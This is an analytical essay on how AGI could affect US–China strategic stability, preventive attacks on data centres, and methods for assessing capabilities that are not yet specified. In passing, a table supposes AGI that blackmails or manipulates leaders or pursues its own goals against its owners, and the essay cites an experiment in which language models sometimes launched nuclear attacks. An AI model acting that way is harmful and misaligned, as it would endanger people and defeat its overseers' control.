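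Even an analyst who thinks AGI is impossible has to take such a leader into account, because the leader's decision does not depend on the analyst's estimate of AGI's power.

Mueller argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that stability depends less on how fast AGI approaches than on what leaders believe about it. He doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks armed forces and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. He also thinks a leader with a motive for war must still decide that attacking is a good idea. China's leaders might expect the United States to reach AGI first and still prefer to copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

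Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance, and warns that they can conflict. Hiding and hardening data centres makes sabotage less likely to succeed, but also removes a vulnerability that might have reassured a rival. MAIM's supporters want to preserve that vulnerability, while Mazarr would prefer to harden and disperse the data centres.

### Kreps and Brundage on speed

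Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is greatest before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She estimates that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, though systems with some of its properties may come sooner. In her view, a faster race could be safer if governments could see enough of each other's progress to form stable expectations. AGI might then help them avoid misunderstandings by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

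The collection contrasts her view with that of Miles Brundage, who thinks competition makes developers careless. He says companies that once held a model back for many months now often allow outside testers only days or weeks. Governments took years to develop the ideas and agreements that stabilised nuclear deterrence, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. If a state believed that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, the pressure to strike first might become overwhelming. Brundage calls this "preemptive war", though an attack to stop a future capability is preventive.

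The power-shift model partly supports Brundage. With a war cost of 1, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning falls by 0.3 in one year, but not if the same fall is spread evenly over five. Even in the slower case, peace requires the rising state to let its rival have 94 per cent of the stake in the first year. It is hard to imagine the United States or China offering that much.

Kreps could reply that a longer wait leaves more time for a mistake. If the annual risk of an attack were 1 per cent for 20 years, the total risk would be about 18 per cent. A three-year race would be slightly safer if the annual risk were 5 per cent, for a total of about 14 per cent, but more dangerous if it were 10 per cent, for a total of about 27 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how much a faster race would raise the annual risk.

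Her argument also assumes that information reassures governments, but Powell's account of the 1930s suggests that it may not. As Britain learned more about Hitler, it became more confident that he was an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy, and war became more likely. Inspections that confirmed a rival was about to become dominant could likewise remove the doubt that had kept a government from attacking.

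### What governments appear to believe

Public evidence of Chinese military thinking about AGI is scarce. One example is an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University, published on 21 January 2025 in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's armed forces. Hu was the chief designer of the armed forces' first large computer wargaming system. They argue that AGI would speed up science as well as improve existing weapons. Better information might prevent some wars that begin with a miscalculation, but it could also make leaders overconfident. If AGI favoured the attacker, striking first could become the best defence. They urge readers to consider how to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI.

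The article shows that two senior military academics took preventive or preemptive attack seriously as a danger, but not that China's leaders share their view or that anyone is planning such an attack. It appeared on a page for debate, and the two academics also warned that people could easily overestimate an adversary's AGI. Their argument seems to have had no public follow-up, as Chinese military writers turned to practical subjects such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

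China's civilian policy also seems more concerned with using AI than with reaching AGI first. Its August 2025 plan aims for 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so a Western reader may mistake a document about ordinary software for evidence of a race to AGI. Rong and Hu largely avoided this ambiguity by using the English abbreviation.

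According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see the competition as gradual and consider widespread use as important as having the best model. He thinks American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there. But he wrote before the Axios report and the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026, either of which might have changed opinions in Beijing.

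American statements can also shape Chinese beliefs. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Congress has not created one, but a Chinese official could reasonably read the proposal as a sign of what Washington wants. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such a project partly because they expect China to try to stop it.

None of this shows what a leader would believe in a crisis. A government considering sabotage would have good reason to keep quiet about it, so the lack of public alarm is only weak evidence that governments are not alarmed.

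### Whether analysts can make the danger worse

Research on AI and war reaches the governments it describes. Rong and Hu cite the American experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models sometimes launched nuclear attacks, but credit it to Cornell University, which only hosts the website where the researchers posted it. The finding reached Chinese officers accurately enough, but an exaggerated claim could have reached them just as easily.

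This problem is unusually acute for MAIM because it works only if governments accept its premises. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. Persuading officials of this might prevent a disaster if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, it could prepare two nuclear powers to attack each other's data centres over a threat that does not yet exist.

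Mueller advises the United States not to oversell the military potential of AGI while it leads the race and its rival feels insecure. He admits that the government has fairly little influence here, because companies and individuals with a financial interest in AI have strong reasons to oversell it. If independent analysts stayed silent, those companies would have even more influence. Analysts would do better to publish how likely they think a dangerous capability is and why it might fail. Fearon's chapter on nuclear deterrence partly does this, and a leader who accepted its argument would see less reason to panic about a rival's AGI.

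It is uncertain how much influence analysts have. Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines about human extinction and found that they had only a small effect on the public's fear of an AI catastrophe, but officials who receive repeated classified briefings might change their minds more.

### Restraint, resilience and shared danger

Mazarr bases his alternative to MAIM on a different forecast, in which superintelligence emerges through many small steps and arrives in some fields long before others. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries and factories would still have to make its products, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. In the power-shift model, *D* would therefore stay small in any one year.

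He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also collect better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and data centres more resilient. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium".

The promise alone would not solve the commitment problem, because a frightened government could break it. It also would not bind the rising state to use its future power gently, though Mazarr does want governments to show restraint in using new AI capabilities. Resilience is more useful because it doesn't depend on trust. In the sabotage example, cutting the chance of success from a half to a tenth would turn an average gain of 1.75 into a small loss. The investment is harder to reconcile with reassurance, because if two countries both spend heavily to avoid falling behind, each may think the other is racing.

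If Mazarr is wrong and one project suddenly pulls ahead, resilience could leave its rival with no option between submission and war. The rival's choice would then depend on whether the leading country could still retaliate. MAIM keeps sabotage available for that situation but makes it more tempting in every other situation.

Fuerst's doctoral dissertation at Emory University offers some support for reassurance. Using a game-theoretic model, he argues that researchers generally overrate the danger of power shifts, because rising states have strong incentives to convince declining ones that their fears are unwarranted. An American president might find it difficult to reassure other states if AI companies were at the same time promising investors an enormous and lasting lead.

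In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest one, both would grow most if they cooperated, but both choose sabotage. As an invented example, suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim 0. Each then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

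Root finds that adding decisive new weapons, repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike makes the situation worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, since players who meet again can often enforce cooperation by punishing a betrayal. One reason this might fail here, based on Fearon's gunslinger example, is that a player eliminated by the first betrayal cannot punish anyone.

When Root adds risks that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or systems with the wrong goals, cooperation becomes possible. In the invented example, suppose each decision to sabotage also lowers both countries' payoffs, because secretive and hurried development makes an accident more likely. If each decision lowers them by more than 1, each country does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

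But the shared loss can restrain only governments that believe in it. Chinese officials might read the Axios report mainly as evidence of a hidden American lead, which would give them a reason to consider sabotage. If they and American officials focused more on the companies' difficulty in controlling the models, the report would give both governments a reason to slow down.

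## Ways to analyse a system that cannot yet be specified

Officials in Washington and Beijing may have to respond to AI models whose abilities nobody outside the companies that built them can describe. Analysts who advise these officials have several methods between ignoring such models and assuming they can do anything, neither of which would help the officials much. Analysts can look for things that no intelligence could do, suppose that AGI exists and work out the consequences, divide AGI into smaller capabilities, or look for policies that work tolerably well with or without AGI.

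### Things that no intelligence could do

James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, offers an alternative to Calvinball by setting limits on what AGI could do. He uses well-established results in physics, mathematics and social science to list feats that would remain impossible however intelligent the machine was.

Physics gives the firmest limits. AGI will not invent faster-than-light travel, for instance, but few defence ministries were worried about that.

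Randomisation is more useful. If a general chooses among several lines of attack by tossing coins in private, AGI cannot know the choice before the order goes out. Classical mechanics makes the toss predictable in principle, but AGI would not have the detailed measurements required. Randomisation limits prediction but not observation. No computer can work out in advance a course that a submarine captain picks at random, but a sensor along the route may still detect the submarine.

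Complexity and missing information also limit forecasts. Fearon doubts that AGI could predict with certainty whether the United States and China will fight a war in 2028, because the outcome depends on a vast number of small, mostly invisible interactions. Better data would help less than one might expect. If small errors in a forecast doubled every two days, for example, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate would extend it by about 40.

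Fearon's last group of limits concerns collective choice. AGI might have a brilliant design for drone swarms, but the people building and using them would have different goals and information they did not share with each other. He cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining individual preferences into a group decision can meet a few modest conditions at once.

Arrow's theorem is probably the weakest limit for military purposes, because it assumes that nobody acts as a dictator, while armies have commanders who can impose decisions. A state that replaced its factory workers and staff officers with obedient machines would have fewer conflicting preferences to reconcile, though it would still have to gather scattered information.

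Fearon adds that AGI cannot settle questions of value. It could not tell a leader how much a successful surprise attack is worth compared with peace, and in Schelling's model the decision to attack depends on that comparison.

He accepts that all these bounds are necessarily loose. A commenter on the essay *superintelligence is not omniscience* shows how loose by imagining an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at 100 times human speed. It would not be omniscient, but no existing army or research institute could compete with it. A list of impossible feats is useful for rejecting extreme scenarios but helps little in assessing less extreme ones.

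### Whether hard problems protect anyone

Edward Geist and Alvin Moon looked for limits of this kind in a 2025 RAND working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. According to Fearon, they discuss constraints from computational complexity and the laws of physics.

The two can reinforce each other. For example, an ordinary computer at room temperature must use at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit. Two hundred radar contacts, each of which may be real or false, allow about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ combinations. A computer that checked them all and erased only one bit for each would need as much energy as the Sun gives off in roughly 400,000 years. Greater intelligence would not help if checking every combination were the only way to find the answer.

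But the writer Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that there usually is another way. Gwern is answering people who infer from complexity theory that AI can never be much more effective than humans. Like Lin, Gwern distinguishes exact answers to the worst cases from what is needed in practice. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard hard problem, yet programs have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible.

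Gwern adds that one can often replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow markings on the floor, and a navy that could not search an ocean might try to follow each submarine from the moment it left port. An attacker can also avoid the hard part. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed the US National Security Agency intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and tapping cables, none of which requires solving the mathematical problem behind the encryption. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that to defeat humanity, robots would only need to be smarter than people and have better "imperfect heuristics".

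A nearly perfect answer is good enough for routing supply trucks but not for a disarming strike. War also differs from route planning because an opponent chooses the problem. Gwern mentions Quicksort, a sorting method that is usually fast but can be slowed badly by an adversary who supplies data in an awkward order. A defender might arrange decoys to slow a tracking program in the same way, and worst-case results would then matter again. The defender would have to know which arrangements slow the attacker's software and have enough decoys to create them.

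Cryptographers deliberately create problems that are hard to solve. An essay on Pebblebed's company blog cites their success as evidence that such problems could constrain even strong AI, and says that serious people are mostly not worried about AI making cryptography obsolete. The discoveries of December 2026 make that confidence look premature, at least for some methods. Most cryptography in everyday use relies on unproven conjectures that certain problems are hard.

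AI models had refuted another conjectured limit in October. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the conjecture, proposed in 1999, that the worst-case time needed to solve a standard type of logical puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it separately, but that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the result does not provide a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

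An analyst who had cited the hypothesis as a limit on military AI would have been wrong in theory but right in practice. Anyone who relies on such a limit should therefore say whether it is a theorem or a conjecture, and how large a problem must be before the limit matters.

### Supposing that AGI exists

In conditional analysis, the analyst assumes that AGI exists and uses existing knowledge of weapons and politics to work out what would follow, as Weisiger did for conventional war. This avoids the question of when AGI will arrive. The conclusions describe what would happen if AGI had a particular capability.

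RAND uses a version of this method in its "Day After AGI" exercises. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and participants respond to a scenario that is both an acute crisis for the United States and a step towards a world transformed by AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of these exercises in which the advice depended on how participants defined AGI and whether they assumed that the first country to build it would gain a large advantage.

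The table shows why the definition of AGI matters so much. Each row pairs a different assumption about what AGI includes with the plausible consequences for a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

| What the assumed AGI can do | Likely effect on retaliation |
|---|---|
| Analyse data that armed forces already collect | Mobile launchers become easier to find, submarines only slightly |
| Design new sensors and interceptors, which people then build | Retaliation may weaken over several years, while rivals watch the construction |
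| Run the factories as well | Retaliation may weaken before a rival can respond |
| Reliably blackmail or manipulate leaders | Retaliation may fail although the weapons survive |
| Pursue its own goals against its owner's wishes | No government gains an advantage it can depend on |

Two analysts who start from different rows can reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about nuclear strategy. Analysts should say whether the rival has the same AGI, since that could reverse the result in several rows. They should not assume that AGI will necessarily strengthen the country that builds it. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, looks at how the United States or China might lose power as well as gain it.

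A more exact definition makes the exercise easier. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), describes a superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and would finish at least ten times faster. An analyst could ask what a research field of that size might discover about tracking submarines in a decade, then suppose that the discoveries arrive within a year, though tests at sea would still take time.

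An analyst who assumes that a future system has more abilities can draw more definite conclusions, but the assumption is less likely to be true. If four abilities are independent and each has a 60 per cent chance of existing by a given date, the chance that all four will exist by then is only 13 per cent.

Readers of a study can also easily mistake a conditional conclusion for a forecast. Suppose AGI would create a 30 per cent chance that a country loses its secure second strike, and AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving during the planning period. The chance that the country loses its second strike in this way is then 1.5 per cent, but a minister who reads the study quickly may think it is 30 per cent.

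An analysis that begins on the day AGI exists also skips the years before it, when a preventive attack may be most tempting.

### Capabilities that analysts can watch for

Analysts can instead divide AGI into capabilities that would matter even if a fully general system never appeared. A meeting report from the Federation of American Scientists (2026) supports this approach. Participants thought benchmark-based definitions of AI were poorly suited to judging strategic risk, and preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work independently for long periods, or affect military outcomes.

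Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at RAND (2026) divide AI's effect on warfare into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) covers only the cyber field, in more detail. Sulmeyer identifies three characteristics that have kept most known cyber operations from having strategic effects and asks how AI is likely to change each one. He expects AI to change some more than others, which a single forecast about "AI and cyberwar" would hide.

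To assess nuclear stability, an analyst would pair each capability with a sign that would change the assessment. The first row of the table comes from Pimpale's argument about cheaper military hardware, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Capability | Why it matters | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Much cheaper satellites | A rival could watch mobile launchers almost continuously | Prices per satellite fall sharply and a government orders thousands |
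| Faster discovery of software flaws | An attacker might enter a command network | Models find serious flaws in well-tested software faster than its owners can repair them |
| Reliable tracking of submarines | Submarines might not survive a first strike | A navy follows its own submarines for weeks in exercises, or rivals change their patrols |
| Automated weapons production | Defenders would have less time to respond | The time from a new design to mass delivery falls from years to months |

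Part of the second sign is already visible. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. These flaws let someone who already has limited access to a computer gain more control over it, but they do not show that anyone could enter an isolated command network. The repairs also help defenders, so an analyst would want to know how quickly organisations installed them.

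Price can also be a sign. The same report estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task is falling at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a search for software flaws that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A danger that only a superpower can create today could later come from a small state or a criminal gang. The estimate may be too optimistic, but anyone can check it by repeating the task each year and recording the cost.

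A warning sign is informative only if it is more likely to appear when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival will soon be able to track submarines. If the analyst would have a 60 per cent chance of seeing a certain kind of naval exercise when that is true and a 10 per cent chance when it is false, seeing one should raise the estimate to 40 per cent. Seeing none should lower it to about 5 per cent.

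Secrecy makes such observations much less informative. If the rival hides its exercises so well that the first figure is only 15 per cent, seeing one raises the estimate to just 14 per cent, and seeing none barely changes it. The method therefore works better for large satellite fleets than for software.

A sign also has to come early enough to act on. If a navy needs eight years to build a new kind of submarine, two years' warning is of little use for that purpose, though it may be enough to buy decoys or change patrol routes. Analysts should write down the sign and the planned response in advance, because the AI effect may otherwise lead them to dismiss the sign when it appears.

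Breaking AGI into parts can also hide what makes it dangerous, which is that many capabilities might arrive together. If four capabilities each had an independent 10 per cent chance of appearing in a given year, the chance of all four appearing that year would be 1 in 10,000. If all four depended on the same breakthrough in general models, that chance could be close to 10 per cent. A government with a good plan for each capability might not have the engineers or the money to carry out all four plans at once.

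### Policies for either future

A government may have to act before any of these signs appear. It can then look for policies that would work reasonably well whether or not AGI arrived. To compare them, the analyst has to list the possible futures and policies and estimate how each policy would fare in each future.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry, including its companies and data centres, more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they change. The name comes from nuclear strategy, in which a country with a secure second strike can ride out an attack instead of launching on warning. The strategy's main aim is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow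 it down.

Like Mazarr's proposal, the strategy uses resilience to make sabotage less tempting. The countermeasures are meant to let the United States answer new weapons quickly, so that it has less reason to panic about a rival's progress. Much of this would be worth having even without AGI, since ordinary hackers and power cuts also threaten data centres.

The strategy would be hard to sustain if a rival's lead kept growing. Suppose the rival introduced a new kind of threat every six months and each took a year to counter. The United States could keep up by working on two countermeasures at a time. But if AI halved the interval between threats every year, the number of countermeasures in progress would have to double every year, unless American AI also sped up their development. Resilience would then give the United States more time, but the country would still need a plan for using it.

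Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for aims that people with different forecasts could share. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that keeps people in meaningful control of their future, and enough stability among rival states to establish that way of living. They call the two interdependent, which makes sense because governments that expect an attack will not put much effort into careful development, and a government that cannot control its AI cannot promise a rival that the AI will behave.

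These aims are broad enough to attract support in China. An article from Fudan University praises the report for treating AGI as a question of preserving human agency and keeping options open. Agreement on such broad aims may not last once governments discuss inspections or limits on chips.

A later RAND paper is more specific. Under its "Freedom of Action" strategy, as summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the United States would spend money now to keep its choices open. It would build tools to verify possible agreements, improve its view of AI development at home and abroad, and prepare emergency plans. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six types of national strategy and similarly identifies several "no-regret" steps that could serve as the foundation of a comprehensive strategy.

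However, keeping options open has drawbacks. A verification tool that nobody uses still takes engineers away from other work, and some choices exclude each other, such as hardening data centres and leaving them exposed to reassure a rival. Analysts therefore need to check any claim that a measure is "no regret".

### A regret table

In decision theory, a policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available policy would have produced in that future. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units. Near-term preparation might mean better early warning and training for watch officers, and AGI preparation might mean new submarines and heavily protected data centres.

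| Policy | Loss without AGI | Loss with AGI | Regret without AGI | Regret with AGI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term preparation | 10 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| AGI preparation | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Mixed policy | 15 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The mixed policy is not the best choice in either future, but its largest regret is only 10. A government that wanted to avoid a serious mistake and had no idea how likely AGI was could therefore choose it.

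A government willing to estimate the probability of AGI, *p*, can instead compare expected losses, which are 10 + 90*p* for near-term preparation, 30 + 10*p* for AGI preparation and 15 + 35*p* for the mixed policy. The mixed policy has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 9 and 60 per cent. Two officials who put the chance of AGI at 15 and 50 per cent could therefore agree on the mixed policy.

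This agreement depends entirely on the invented losses, which an analyst would have to defend. The mixed policy looks good because the table is based on the assumption that the first steps of each kind of preparation bring most of the benefit. If the mixed policy's losses were exactly halfway between those of the other two policies, 20 without AGI and 70 with it, its largest regret would be 30, and AGI preparation would be the safer choice by this rule. The mixed policy would also never have the lowest expected loss, whatever the probability of AGI.

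Under the rule of choosing the smallest maximum regret, adding a policy can also change the choice between the existing ones. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that would bring a loss of 60 without AGI but only 10 with it. The largest regret rises to 40 for the mixed policy and 30 for AGI preparation, and is 50 for the crash programme. The rule now selects AGI preparation, although the original three policies have not changed. An official could therefore influence the result by adding an extreme option.

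The table also treats the probability of AGI as independent of the policy. That would be wrong if a government prepared for AGI by trying to build it sooner, or if its preparations led a rival to speed up.

The most important estimate is the loss of 100 for near-term preparation in a world with AGI, which makes sense if AGI could end secure retaliation. If Fearon is right that it could not, that loss might be only 44, and the mixed policy's loss 42. Near-term preparation would then have the smallest maximum regret, at 4, and the lowest expected loss unless the probability of AGI was above about 71 per cent. Two officials who agreed on when AGI would arrive could still choose different policies if they disagreed about whether submarines would survive it.
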